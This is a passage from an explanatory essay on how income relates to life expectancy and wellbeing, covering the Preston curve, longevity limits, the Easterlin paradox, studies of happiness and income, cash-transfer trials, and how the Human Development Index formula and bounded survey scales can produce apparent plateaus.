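It is less clear that the money itself keeps people alive. Some people are poor because illness has lowered their earnings. Chetty and colleagues reduced this problem by measuring income two years before mortality, but a chronic illness can hold down someone's pay for decades. Life expectancy also varied by location. Among men in the poorest twentieth, it differed by more than six years between New York, San Francisco, Dallas and Detroit, compared with one year among men in the richest twentieth. Across the country, poor people lived longer in places where fewer of them smoked, but their life expectancy was not significantly correlated with access to medical care.

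In *The rising income gradient in life expectancy in Sweden over six decades*, Hagen, Laun and colleagues (2025) found that the gap in life expectancy between men at the top and bottom of the income distribution grew from 3.5 years in the 1960s to 10.9 years in the 2010s. For women, it grew from 3.8 years in the 1970s to 8.6 years. Life expectancy rose in every income group, but it rose most among the rich.

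Incomes in Sweden became more equal until about 1990 and social spending rose, yet the gap in life expectancy between rich and poor widened throughout. If money were the main cause, the gap should have narrowed while incomes became more equal. Hagen and colleagues conclude that some third factor is associated with both income and long life. Much of the widening came from preventable causes of death, which suggests that habits contributed. In 1968, the poorest fifth of Swedish men were slightly less likely to smoke than the richest fifth. By 2017, their odds of smoking were 4.6 times those of the richest fifth.

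Sweden pays for health care through taxes, and the poorest and richest quarters gained almost equally from the fall in deaths that treatment alone can avert. This counts against the possibility that money matters more now than it did in the 1960s, when people could do less to avoid a heart attack. But among men, about half of the difference in gains came from causes of death that either treatment or prevention can avert, so medical care may also have contributed. The gradient therefore seems to depend a good deal on who adopts healthier habits first, and perhaps partly on who benefits most from medicine. It is therefore weak evidence that giving people more income or energy would add the years that the curve implies.

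### Whether longevity is nearing a limit

The Preston curve might also be flat at the top because human bodies wear out. In that case, neither more income nor better public health would raise life expectancy much further.

Life expectancy can increase because fewer people die early or because the typical age at death goes up. Haas and Sunde separate the two by fitting a model in which the risk of death rises exponentially with age. Its parameters include the most common age at death and how widely deaths spread around that age. Once nearly everyone reaches old age, few early deaths are left to prevent, so further gains must come from old people living longer.

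Rich countries are already well into this change. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) covers 23 of them. It uses cohort life expectancy, the average length of life of people born in a given year, rather than the usual measure based on a single year's death rates. In the leading country, cohort life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. Had this continued, people born in 1980 could have expected to live to 100.

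People born since 1939 are mostly still alive, so Andrade and colleagues forecast the rest of their lives with six different methods. The methods put the gain at between 0.22 and 0.29 years per birth year, a slowdown of 37 to 52%, and no generation born by 2000 reaches an average of 100. Their breakdown for Switzerland shows where the slowdown comes from:

| Age | Gain per birth year, born 1900–1938 | Gain per birth year, born 1939–2000 |
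|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 5 to 20 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 20 to 40 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Over 60 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| All ages | 0.52 | 0.20 |

More than half of the slowdown in life expectancy gains comes from children under five. Many young children in Switzerland once died and very few do now, so further reductions in child deaths can add little more to life expectancy. This saturation has already happened, regardless of how accurate the forecasts for older people prove to be.

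Forecasters have often been too pessimistic about longevity. Andrade and colleagues tested five of their methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans they could observe, and some of the methods predicted lives that were too short. For the leading country, errors of that size would explain 13 to 79% of the forecast shortfall, depending on the method. When Andrade and colleagues doubled the future decline in death rates, the forecast Swiss gain rose from 0.20 to 0.32 years per birth year, still well below 0.52.

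Andrade and colleagues say that their results are not evidence for or against a biological limit. Jay Olshansky, a professor of public health, has argued for decades that one is close. In a 2024 paper, he and his colleagues studied long-lived populations between 1990 and 2019. Average life expectancy rose in that period but maximum lifespan did not, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024). Olshansky and colleagues expect at most 15% of women and 5% of men to reach 100 unless medicine can slow ageing itself, according to the German medical magazine sportärztezeitung.

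Maximum lifespan is a weak guide to what most people can expect, since it depends on a handful of record holders. Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122, still holds the record. *Probabilistic forecasting of maximum human lifespan by 2100 using Bayesian population projections* recounts that researchers who doubt there is a fixed limit cite the large fall in death rates among people in their eighties and nineties. That fall may be slowing. Callaway, Strozza and colleagues (2025), in *Ageing populations*, find that life expectancy in high-income countries is still rising, but more slowly, especially among the oldest. These findings are about as consistent with a limit to what current medicine can do as with a limit set by biology.

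### What longer healthy lives would do to the plateau

The effect of a treatment that slowed ageing on the Preston curve would depend on its price. If it were as cheap as a vaccine, the whole curve would shift up and the plateau would stay flat. If it cost a million dollars, the rich would buy it first, and the flat part of the curve would slope upward. The present plateau therefore reflects what resources can buy with today's medicine, and it could disappear without any change in human nature.

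Longer lives would also take more energy in total. Someone who uses 75 GJ a year uses 6,000 GJ over 80 years and 9,000 GJ over 120. If the number of births stayed the same, living to 120 instead of 80 would eventually make the population and its energy use 50% larger. Energy use per person per year would stay the same, assuming the added years were healthy. Callaway and colleagues find that healthy life expectancy has generally risen, but the share of life spent in good health differs between countries, and years of frailty bring heavy spending on care.

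Some measures of wellbeing would not reflect the benefit of living longer. If people rated their lives at 8 out of 10 for 120 years instead of 80, average life satisfaction would still be 8, and a graph of satisfaction against energy use would be as flat as before.

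## Income, life satisfaction and day-to-day feeling

For fifty years, economists and psychologists have disagreed about whether more money makes people in rich countries happier. They disagree partly because some compare rich and poor people within one country, some compare rich and poor countries, and others compare the same country before and after decades of growth.

### The Easterlin paradox

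In 1974, the economist Richard Easterlin reported that richer people were happier than poorer people in the same country, but that countries did not become happier as they grew richer. He suggested that this pattern, now called the Easterlin paradox, arises because people judge their income by the standards of their own society. A raise improves someone's position relative to their neighbours only if the neighbours' incomes grow more slowly.

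Income and happiness are linked across countries, contrary to another of Easterlin's findings. *Income and Subjective Well-Being* (Tay, Zyphur and Batz, 2018) reports that Ruut Veenhoven re-examined Easterlin's two data sets in 1991 and found correlations of 0.51 and 0.59. Those samples had only 14 and 9 countries, and a larger one gave 0.84.

Researchers still disagree about whether economic growth makes people happier over time. In 2010, Easterlin and colleagues reported that in 34 nations income and happiness rose and fell together in the short run but had no relationship over ten years or more. Other researchers, including Veenhoven, have found that happiness rises with national income over time. The United States is often cited in support of Easterlin. Lane (2026), in *Don't Produce, Be Happy*, shows that the average American's rating of their life fell from 7.12 out of 10 in 2014 to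 6.95 in 2020, and puts the total fall since 2014 at 4%.

### The logarithmic reply

Many researchers came to accept the compromise view that money makes people happier only until it meets their basic needs. They put the threshold between $8,000 and $25,000 of income per person. In *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, Stevenson and Wolfers (2013) point out that Easterlin never held this view and that much of the support for it came from judging graphs by eye.

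To test it, they used the Gallup World Poll, which asks people to place their lives on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best possible). They fitted this line to the averages of 155 countries:

wellbeing = α + β × log(GDP per person)

β is how much wellbeing rises with each one-unit increase in log income. They measured wellbeing in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers spread within a country, and let β differ below and above $15,000. It was 0.25 among poorer countries and 0.67 among richer ones. If money stopped mattering above $15,000, β should have dropped to zero there.

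An extra dollar still does less for people in rich countries. The gain per dollar is β divided by income, so at $40,000 it is less than a seventh of what it is at $2,000, even with the steeper slope.

The result was less clear in smaller surveys. The World Values Survey gave ten estimates for countries above $15,000, and three of them were too imprecise to rule out a slope of zero. But none of the surveys gave good evidence of a flatter slope among rich countries.

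Stevenson and Wolfers found the same pattern within countries. They compared people above and below a household income of $15,000 in 98 countries, and the slope was steeper above it in 61 of them. An American poll from 2007 had unusually high income categories:

| Household income | "Very happy" | People asked |
|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 35% | 24 |
| $40,000 to $50,000 | 46% | 100 |
| $75,000 to $100,000 | 60% | 107 |
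| $150,000 to $250,000 | 70% | 57 |
| Over $500,000 | 100% | 8 |

Eight people are too few to say much about the very rich, but there is no sign of a plateau below them.

None of this directly answers Easterlin, whose remaining claim is about growth over time. Stevenson and Wolfers mostly left that question to other work because comparable surveys over long periods are hard to assemble. But the logarithm does make the American example less puzzling. Across all 155 countries β is 0.33, so a doubling of income goes with 0.23 standard deviations, or about half a point on the ladder if a standard deviation is about two points, as is typical. At 2% growth a year, incomes take 35 years to double. The line therefore predicts a rise of less than a tenth of a point between 2014 and 2020, and many other changes in American life could hide a rise that small. Countries that have grown fast for decades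 are a better test, because their incomes have doubled more than once. (Even there, people may use the answer scale differently as their country gets richer.)

### The plateau at $75,000

All these results concern how people judge their lives, but how they feel during the day could relate to income differently. Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, compared the two using more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of Americans. Life evaluation rose steadily with log income, while emotional wellbeing rose only up to about $75,000 a year.

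The famous $75,000 figure is only the midpoint of a survey category that ran from $60,000 to $90,000. In 2018, the psychologist Andrew Jebb and colleagues also found plateaus in worldwide Gallup data. Emotional wellbeing levelled off at $60,000 to $75,000, and life evaluation at around $95,000. The plateau in life evaluation contradicts the findings of Kahneman and Deaton, as well as those of Stevenson and Wolfers. In most countries very few people earn $95,000, so the top of the curve depends on a small number of respondents.

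Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, measured feelings as they happened. An app prompted 33,391 employed American adults at random moments to answer "How do you feel right now?" on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good", collecting 1.7 million reports. Average feeling rose linearly with log income, and the slope was practically the same above $80,000 (0.110) as below it (0.109).

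The participants were volunteers, so they may not represent the country. Killingsworth argues that a biased sample would be unlikely to produce such a straight line, and that the participants' incomes closely match those in the census. Life satisfaction also rose with log income in this group, as it does in representative surveys.

### Who stops getting happier

Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked together to find out why their results conflicted, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In the resulting paper, *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023), they agreed that both original studies had produced valid results. They suspected that the plateau existed only among unhappy people and that averaging had hidden it in Killingsworth's data.

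To check, they sorted the people in each income band from least to most happy. They then followed the same position in the ranking, such as the person happier than exactly 15% of the band, from low incomes to high ones:

| Position in the happiness ranking | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (least happy) | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.52 |
| 15% | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 20% | 1.84 | 0.62 |
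| 25% | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 30% | 1.33 | 1.21 |
| 35% | 1.26 | 1.21 |

Among the least happy 15 to 20% of people, happiness rises quickly with log income up to $100,000 and then almost stops rising. In the middle of the happiness ranking, it rises at about the same rate throughout. Among the happiest 30%, it rises faster above $100,000 than below. The flattening at the bottom and the acceleration at the top roughly cancel out, which is partly why average happiness follows close to a straight line.

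Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that money can't relieve the miseries that remain at an income of $100,000, such as bereavement or clinical depression. This is plausible, but they didn't follow anyone whose income changed. The least happy 15% of people with incomes of $200,000 are different people from the least happy 15% with incomes of $50,000, so we don't know how a particular depressed person would fare with more money.

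Kahneman and Deaton missed the rise among happier people because their questions could distinguish the unhappy from everyone else but could not measure degrees of happiness. Respondents to the Gallup survey could only answer yes or no when asked whether they had felt, for example, enjoyment or sadness during much of the previous day. Someone who is fairly happy and someone who is delighted both answer yes, and at high incomes the average score for positive feelings was 89% of the maximum. According to Killingsworth, Jebb's study also used a yes-or-no measure of feelings. The well-known plateau in feelings was therefore largely a ceiling effect, and feelings really levelled off only among a minority.

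Capra and Kniesner (2025), in *Daniel Kahneman's Underappreciated Last Published Paper*, read the joint paper as showing that the marginal utility of income, the benefit of one more dollar, is no lower at high incomes than at low ones. They use this to argue against giving extra weight to poor people when governments compare costs and benefits. But the slopes in the joint paper are for log income, so they measure the difference associated with a given percentage increase in income. For a dollar to do as much good at $200,000 as at $50,000, the slope would have to be four times as steep at $200,000. For most people in the study, it was about the same or lower.

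*The Price of Happiness* (Killingsworth, 2024) reports that average happiness rose almost perfectly in line with log income from $10,000 to over $500,000. If income causes this difference, an extra dollar would raise happiness ten times as much for someone on $20,000 as for someone on $200,000, and redistribution from rich to poor would add a great deal to total happiness.

### The very wealthy

Few surveys reach people with incomes far above $500,000. In another 2024 study, Killingsworth compared the 33,000 working Americans with two groups from earlier research: millionaires from around the world and members of the Forbes 400 (a list of the richest Americans). According to BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024), both groups were significantly happier than people earning more than $500,000 a year.

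According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, people on low incomes in the study rated their satisfaction at just above 4 on a 7-point scale, and the wealthiest groups rated theirs at close to 6. The gap between the wealthy and people on middle incomes was nearly three times the gap between middle and low incomes.

A logarithmic relationship between income and satisfaction would predict roughly this gap if the wealthy had high enough incomes. Going from $15,000 to $75,000 multiplies income by five, so a gap three times as large would require multiplying $75,000 by five three more times, to about $9 million a year. Members of the Forbes 400 could easily have that much, but most millionaires don't. Either millionaires' satisfaction rises faster than the logarithm of income, or they differ from other people in ways besides money. For example, they might own businesses or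 have been unusually cheerful before they got rich. The earlier studies also didn't measure how the wealthy felt from moment to moment, so they can't show whether daily feelings keep improving at such high incomes.

### How much difference money makes

The effects are small for any one person. In Killingsworth's app data, typical happiness was only about five points out of 100 higher at a household income of $250,000 than at $15,000. That gap spans about four doublings of income, so each doubling goes with 1.2 points, or 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 10. Life satisfaction is more sensitive to income. Its correlation with log income was nearly twice that of happiness (0.17 against 0.09), which suggests perhaps 0.3 points per doubling on the 0 to 10 scale.

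A doubling of national income is associated with a half-point difference, which is larger still. This is partly because richer countries also tend to have better hospitals and governments, which benefit residents whatever they earn. A person's income in a single year is also a noisy measure of how well off they usually are, which makes the slope between individuals look flatter than it is.

Income predicts an individual's happiness very badly, with a correlation of 0.09, but Killingsworth also reports correlations of 0.98 or 0.99 between income and the average happiness of each income band. Averaging thousands of people removes the effects of temperament, marriage and illness, which account for far more of the variation between individuals than income does.

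The small correlations can still hide a noticeable gap between the extremes. Tay and colleagues cite a calculation that a correlation of 0.09 can correspond to a gap of 0.40 standard deviations between the richest and poorest people in a country, and a correlation of 0.32 to a gap of 1.23. If happiness follows a bell curve in both groups, this is how often a randomly chosen rich person would be happier than a randomly chosen poor one:

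| Correlation | Gap in standard deviations | Rich person is happier | Overlap of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.40 | 61% of the time | 84% |
| 0.32 | 1.23 | 81% of the time | 54% |

With the smaller gap, guessing who is happier from their incomes is only a little better than tossing a coin.

Other circumstances have small effects too. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, having four times the income made about as much difference to daily feelings as a weekend did, and about twice as much as being married. A headache made more than three times as much difference as the higher income. *What 600 years of combined research reveals about living a happier life* (Broderick, 2026) reports veteran happiness researchers as saying that more money may not make people much happier. This is compatible with happiness continuing to rise with income at every level.

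### Whether the money causes the happiness

Cheerful people may earn more because they are cheerful, and good health can raise both income and happiness, so a correlation between income and happiness doesn't prove that money makes people happier. Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random who gets money.

Most studies of cash transfers have taken place in poor countries. *Cash transfers* (McGuire, Kaiser and Bach-Mortensen, 2020) pooled studies from low- and middle-income countries and found that cash improved wellbeing and mental health by an average of 0.10 standard deviations about two years later. Larger transfers had larger effects. The benefit seemed to fade by about 0.01 standard deviations a year, so some of it would last for a decade. In the version published in 2022, the effect was 0.13 standard deviations for life satisfaction and 0.07 for mental health.

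Trials of cash payments in rich countries have mostly been disappointing. In the largest American trial, households received $1,000 a month for three years, and the researchers could rule out an average improvement in mental health of more than 0.028 standard deviations. A German trial had a very different result. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*, followed 107 people who received €1,200 a month for three years and 1,580 who did not. All were aged 21 to 40, lived alone and had below-average incomes when the trial began. The payments raised recipients' household incomes by 46 to 110%.

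| Effect, in standard deviations | During the payments | 18 months after they ended |
|---|---|---|
| General life satisfaction | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Mental health | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Purpose in life | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Satisfaction with income | 0.55 | 0.13 (not significant) |

An effect of 0.35 standard deviations is roughly 0.7 points on an eleven-point scale, which is more than the logarithmic curve would suggest. The average recipient's income rose by about 60%. On Stevenson and Wolfers's line for life satisfaction across countries, the steeper of their two, that corresponds to 0.2 standard deviations. Because there were only 107 recipients, the true effect could be that low.

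Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the German and American results for mental health. Bohmann and colleagues point out that the American households had three members on average, so each person had less to spend and less say over it. The Americans also worked less because of the payments, while the Germans stayed in work, and German recipients already had health insurance and a stronger safety net. Any of these differences might explain the gap, but we can't tell which from two trials that differ in so many ways. The Americans were poorer, so diminishing returns alone would predict a larger effect in the US than in Germany.

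The German result should be treated with caution because everyone knew whether they were getting the money, and a charity that supports basic income paid for it. Recipients might have exaggerated how well they were doing, and the control group might have been disappointed. Bohmann and colleagues reply that recipients were no keener on basic income than the control group at the end, and that the control group's mental health hardly changed. Recipients also saved about €450 a month more than the control group, or about €16,000 over three years. Many of them probably still had some of this money after the payments stopped, which makes it less surprising that the effect persisted.

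Lotteries provide much larger sums. An early study of a small group of winners found no lasting gain in happiness, and it did a lot to popularise the idea that money doesn't help. Later studies have produced conflicting results, but the best-known recent one, from Sweden, followed winners for up to two decades and found a lasting rise in life satisfaction, with a much weaker effect on daily mood (James 2026, *We tend to think money can't buy lasting life satisfaction*). Bohmann and colleagues put the rise at "merely" 0.034 standard deviations for every $100,000.

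That is close to what the logarithm predicts. Spread over 20 years, $100,000 is $5,000 a year, a 10% raise for a household on $50,000. On Stevenson and Wolfers's line for the ladder question, 10% more income goes with an answer 0.03 standard deviations higher. The comparison is rough, since it mixes countries with households, but we should expect a prize of this size to have a tiny effect.

### Adaptation

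People get used to having more money, which psychologists call adaptation. In the German trial, for example, recipients' satisfaction with their income was 0.68 standard deviations higher than the control group's six months after the payments began, but only 0.35 higher by the end of the three years, although the payments had not changed. Tay and colleagues describe several possible reasons: people who earn more tend to want more, develop more expensive tastes, and compare themselves with richer people than before.

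In the same trial, the effects of extra income on life satisfaction and mental health stayed about the same from year to year. This counts against complete adaptation, which would have made the improvement brief. Recipients reported sleeping longer, and they spent more time with friends. They seem to have got used to the larger income without getting used to the way of life it paid for. The Swedish winners' satisfaction also lasted far longer than the novelty of a prize could.

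Adaptation to one's own income therefore can't be the whole explanation of the Easterlin paradox. Comparison with others is a better candidate, because growth makes people's neighbours richer too, and some of what money buys is rank, which growth can't raise for everyone. Tay and colleagues cite evidence that living in a rich neighbourhood lowers people's wellbeing at a given income, but they also report that living in a rich country raises it. So comparison probably cancels only part of the benefit of growth.

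### Diminishing returns and satiation

Nearly all the evidence suggests that each extra dollar improves wellbeing much less as income rises. It is less clear whether anyone reaches a point where more money stops helping. The least happy fifth of Americans seem to come close at an income of around $100,000, at least in how they feel, but researchers have not found a convincing plateau for most other people. Lagidze's *In a 92-country survey of nearly 54,000 people, well-being kept rising* (2026) also reports no clear plateau, though each step up in income added a little less wellbeing.

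The two possibilities differ little in practice for someone who already has plenty. Even if the whole association between income and happiness in Killingsworth's app data were causal, going from $100,000 a year to $1 million would raise a person's day-to-day happiness by about 0.4 points out of 10.

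## How bounded scales can produce a plateau

Many of the plateaus described so far appear on scales with a maximum, so they could be ceiling effects. The HDI shows most clearly how much of the flattening comes from the scale, because its formula is public.

### The formula of the HDI

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) calculates the index in two steps, according to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025). It begins by converting each indicator to a number between 0 and 1:

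index = (actual value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

| Indicator | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 20 years | 85 years |
| Schooling a child can expect | 0 years | 18 years |
| Average schooling of adults | 0 years | 15 years |
| National income per person | $100 | $75,000 |

A country above a maximum gets a 1 and no more. For income, UNDP uses the natural logarithms of all three amounts, so each doubling adds the same amount to the income index until the cap. The education index is the average of the two schooling indices. The HDI is then the geometric mean of the three results:

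HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

In 2023, for example, Benin had a health index of 0.628, an education index of 0.396 and an income index of 0.550, which gives an HDI of 0.515.

Now take a country whose health and education indices are both 0.9, and let only its income change:

| Income per person | Income index | HDI | HDI if income had no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $18,750 | 0.791 | 0.862 | 0.862 |
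| $37,500 | 0.895 | 0.898 | 0.898 |
| $75,000 | 1 | 0.932 | 0.932 |
| $150,000 | 1 | 0.932 | 0.964 |
| $300,000 | 1 | 0.932 | 0.993 |

Doubling income from $37,500 to $75,000 lifts the HDI from 0.898 to 0.932, but doubling it again adds nothing. This plateau comes entirely from the index's cap on income, though on a graph it would look exactly like saturation.

UNDP's *Human Development Index and its components* (2025) gives Norway an income of $112,710 per person and an HDI of 0.970, just behind Iceland's 0.972. Without the income cap, Norway would score about 0.989 and rank above Iceland.

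The income cap affects only the far right of a graph, since just nine countries were above it in 2023, but the logarithm affects every country. It makes an extra dollar count one-hundredth as much at $50,000 as at $500, regardless of how people in either place are doing. UNDP justifies this by saying that each additional dollar probably expands people's capabilities by less than the one before. That assumption is reasonable, and the happiness surveys broadly support it. But when a plot of the HDI against income, or against energy use that rises with income, shows diminishing returns, they come partly from this assumption.

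### Where the $75,000 came from

UNDP has changed its treatment of high incomes several times, according to *The Sensitivity of the Human Development Index to Assumptions about Income* (Kula, Moyer and Panday, 2024). In 1990, it capped income at a poverty line for industrial countries, worth $8,193 in 2008 dollars. From 1991 to 1998 there was no cap, but income above a threshold counted for very little. UNDP set a $40,000 cap in 1999. In 2013 the cap was the highest observed income, Qatar's $87,478, and since 2014 it has been $75,000.

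For years UNDP defended the HDI's $75,000 income maximum by saying Kahneman and Deaton had shown "virtually no gain in human development and well-being" above that income. But they found a plateau only in daily feelings, not in how people evaluated their lives. Their $75,000 was also the income of an American household, whereas the HDI uses national income per person.

According to the blog post *HDRO removes Kahnemann & Deaton reference after facing criticism* (2024), its writer raised the error with the chief statistician of UNDP's Human Development Report Office in 2022, and the statistician agreed. The reference was still in the notes for the 2021/22 report but not in those for 2023/24. The notes now state that the maximum is $75,000 so that income above it doesn't directly raise a country's score, which describes what any cap does but doesn't explain why this one is set at $75,000.

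Kula and colleagues want UNDP to go back to using the highest observed income as the upper limit of the HDI's income scale. They argue that the HDI rests on Amartya Sen's capability approach, which values people's freedom to choose how to live, and that income stands in for choices the other two components don't capture. They also cite the later studies that found no general plateau in happiness at $75,000.

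A cap can still be justified. Mahbub ul Haq, who created the index with Sen, described its income limit as a level adequate for a reasonable standard of living. An index of whether people have enough can reasonably ignore income above that level, provided nobody cites the resulting plateau as evidence that more income is useless. Using the highest observed income as the maximum also makes each country's score depend on the richest country's income. If that income rose to $150,000, the country in the example with an income of $37,500 would fall from 0.898 to 0.869 even though nothing in it had changed.

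Kula and colleagues also describe the economist Martin Ravallion's objection that the formula puts a much lower value on an extra year of life in poor countries than in rich ones. With UNDP's 2023 figures, one more year of life expectancy raises Benin's score as much as an extra $350 or so of income per person. In Germany the equivalent is about $7,100. In Norway no increase in income could match it, because income there is already above the formula's cap.

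The limits appear to be unchanged in UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), published on 1 December. UNDP's announcement introduces two new indices, on nature and on environmental hazards, but no revision of the HDI. Published scores also fit the old limits. With the components quoted in Bhagatkar's *India Enters the High Human Development Group at 0.700* (2026), the 2025 formula gives India 0.699, against a published 0.700. The formula gives New Zealand 0.940, against the 0.941 in B2B News' *New Zealand holds 17th place in UN human development rankings* (2026). Estonia fits less well, at 0.901 against a published 0.904. Rounding can't explain Estonia's gap, but a change to any of the limits would have moved India's score too, so a misquoted component is more likely.

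### Making the last years count for more

The HDI counts every year of life expectancy equally between 20 and 85. The economic historian Leandro Prados de la Escosura instead treats a year gained near the maximum as a greater achievement. He uses a function that the economist Nanak Kakwani proposed in 1993. With the HDI's limits, and L for life expectancy, it is:

achievement = [ln(85 − 20) − ln(85 − L)] / ln(85 − 20)

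The quantity that matters is 85 − L, the gap still to close. Closing half of it always earns the same credit, however few years that takes:

| Life expectancy | HDI health index | Transformed index |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 60 | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| 70 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| 80 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| 84 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

If life expectancy is measured by the logarithm of its gap from a maximum of 85 years, a rise from 75 to 80 halves the gap from ten years to five and counts almost six times as much as a rise from 40 to 45.

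In *Health, Income, and the Preston Curve* (2023), Prados de la Escosura applied this to historical data on income and life expectancy. Plotted against log income, the transformed measure doesn't flatten. It bends upward, so that rich countries seem to get more than proportional returns. Three invented countries show how this happens:

| Income per person | Life expectancy | Gain in years | Transformed index | Gain in index |
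|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 62 | – | 0.25 | – |
| $8,000 | 73 | 11 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| $32,000 | 80 | 7 | 0.61 | 0.21 |

Each country has four times the income of the one before. The second quadrupling adds fewer years than the first but raises the index more.

The choice between the two measures is a value judgment. Supporters of the transformation point out that cutting deaths among the old is harder than cutting deaths among infants, since a country with a life expectancy of 80 has already used the cheap methods. They also argue that gains at the top tend to come with better health, which a plain count of years ignores. But a year of life is worth about as much to a person in Chad as to one in Japan, and gains at the bottom mostly come from saving small children. The transformation measures how impressive a gain is, yet an extra year of life is still one year even if it took ten times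 the spending of an earlier one. The plain count, ideally adjusted directly for health, is therefore a better measure of how much people benefit from resources.

The results also depend heavily on the maximum chosen. If it were 90 years instead of 85, going from 75 to 80 would count about four times as much as going from 40 to 45, rather than six. With a maximum of 85, the formula also fails for Hong Kong, where life expectancy was 85.5 years in 2023, because it would require the logarithm of a negative number.

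Energy researchers have used the same kind of scale without making an explicit judgment about achievement. On Steinberger and Roberts's curve, the HDI levels off as energy use rises, even though the shortfall from a perfect score keeps shrinking by 39% each time energy use doubles.

The scale can even decide whether a country seems to have slowed down. Daily Baltic's *Estonia holds 37th place in UN human development ranking* (2026) reports that growth in Estonia's HDI has weakened:

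| Period | HDI | Growth of HDI per year | Fall in shortfall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 0.749 to 0.798 | 0.64% | 2.1% |
| 2000–2010 | 0.798 to 0.870 | 0.87% | 4.3% |
| 2010–2025 | 0.870 to 0.904 | 0.26% | 2.0% |

Progress since 2010 has been less than half as fast as in the 1990s by the usual measure, but almost the same speed when measured by the shortfall. It has been slower than in the 2000s by both measures.

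UNDP reports that the world's HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 per year before 2020. The scale's upper limit can't explain this slowdown, because the world average is 0.764, well below the maximum of 1.

### What happens at the top of a 0 to 10 scale

Someone who answers 10 out of 10 can't report an improvement. This makes the average rise more slowly but rarely stops it from rising. Suppose 15% of people answer 10 and everybody's life then gets better by the same amount. The other 85% can still move up, so the average rises by roughly 85% as much as it would on a scale with no upper limit. The average would plateau only if nearly everyone answered 10. No country is close to that, since even the highest national averages on Gallup's ladder are below 8.

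Rescaling is a bigger problem. People may use the numbers differently as life improves, so that a 7 today describes a better life than a 7 did in 1960. The ladder question encourages this because people's idea of the best possible life changes. When people adapt, they go back to feeling as they did before, whereas when they rescale, they are better off but their answers don't show it. A survey that asks only about the present gets the same flat line in both cases.

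Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik tried to separate the two in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (2025), using old American surveys in which people rated both their present and past lives. In a hypothetical example, Americans rate their lives at 7 in one year. Five years later they again say 7, but rate their lives of five years before at 6.5. On the scale they now use, their lives have improved by half a point, although the reported average hasn't changed. After correcting for this rescaling, Prati and Senik find that Americans' wellbeing rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, roughly in step with national income. If they are right, much of the Easterlin paradox in the United States comes from changes in how people use the scale.

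This correction relies on memory, which is a serious weakness. *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better* (2022), by the same two economists, compared what people remembered with what they had said at the time, and found that happy people overstate how much their lives have improved. In a country where most people are fairly happy, that bias would produce some of the hidden progress that the correction finds. The 2025 result is therefore good evidence that wellbeing can rise while answers stay flat, but weaker evidence of how much it rose.

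### Whether answers on a scale can settle averages

Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang make a more basic objection in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019). Answers to happiness questions are ordinal. A person who says 8 is presumably happier than one who says 6, but the step from 6 to 7 may not be the same size as the step from 7 to 8, and averages depend on the size of the steps.

Suppose everyone in country A answers 6, while half the people in country B answer 5 and half answer 8. Country B has the higher average, 6.5 against 6. But if people who answer 5 are much worse off than people who answer 6, the true levels behind the answers 5, 6 and 8 might be 2, 6 and 8. Country B's average would then be 5, below country A's 6. Both sets of values keep the answers in the same order, so we can't tell from the survey which is right.

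The problem remains even if one country's answers are higher throughout. People who give the same answer can differ in how happy they are, and we can't tell by how much among those who give the top answer. Bond and Lang examined nine well-known areas of happiness research, including the Easterlin paradox, and could reverse the standard result in every one by stretching the scale in ways they considered plausible. They also tested the assumption that different groups translate happiness into answers in the same way, and consistently rejected it.

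Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald reply with evidence about behaviour in *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings* (2022). They followed people in three countries for up to four decades, with about 700,000 observations, and tested whether people's ratings predicted what they did next. People who reported lower satisfaction with a job, partner or neighbourhood were more likely to leave it. The relationship was fairly close to a straight line, so moving from 3 to 4 lowered the chance of leaving by about as much as moving from 7 to 8. Such a straight line would be unlikely to appear in several areas of life if the steps on the scale differed greatly in size.

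Some of Bond and Lang's reversals require extreme stretching of the scale, which the study makes hard to believe. The study isn't proof, because the chance of quitting a job need not rise in proportion to misery. It also provides little evidence about rescaling, since people could use evenly spaced steps in both 1980 and 2020 even if the whole scale had shifted in between.

Kaiser and Anthony Lepinteur tested how much stretching matters in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025). They re-estimated more than 30,000 results from wellbeing research in leading economics journals while letting the steps vary in size. Few effects changed direction under plausible departures from equal steps, but even modest departures made the relative size of effects unreliable.

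The shape of the curve depends on whether doubling income raises happiness as much at high incomes as at low ones. So we can be fairly confident that richer people are happier than poorer people, but less confident that happiness rises in a straight line with log income. Someone who believed that the upper steps of the happiness scale are larger than the lower ones could turn the same answers into a curve that bends upward, as Prados de la Escosura did with life expectancy.

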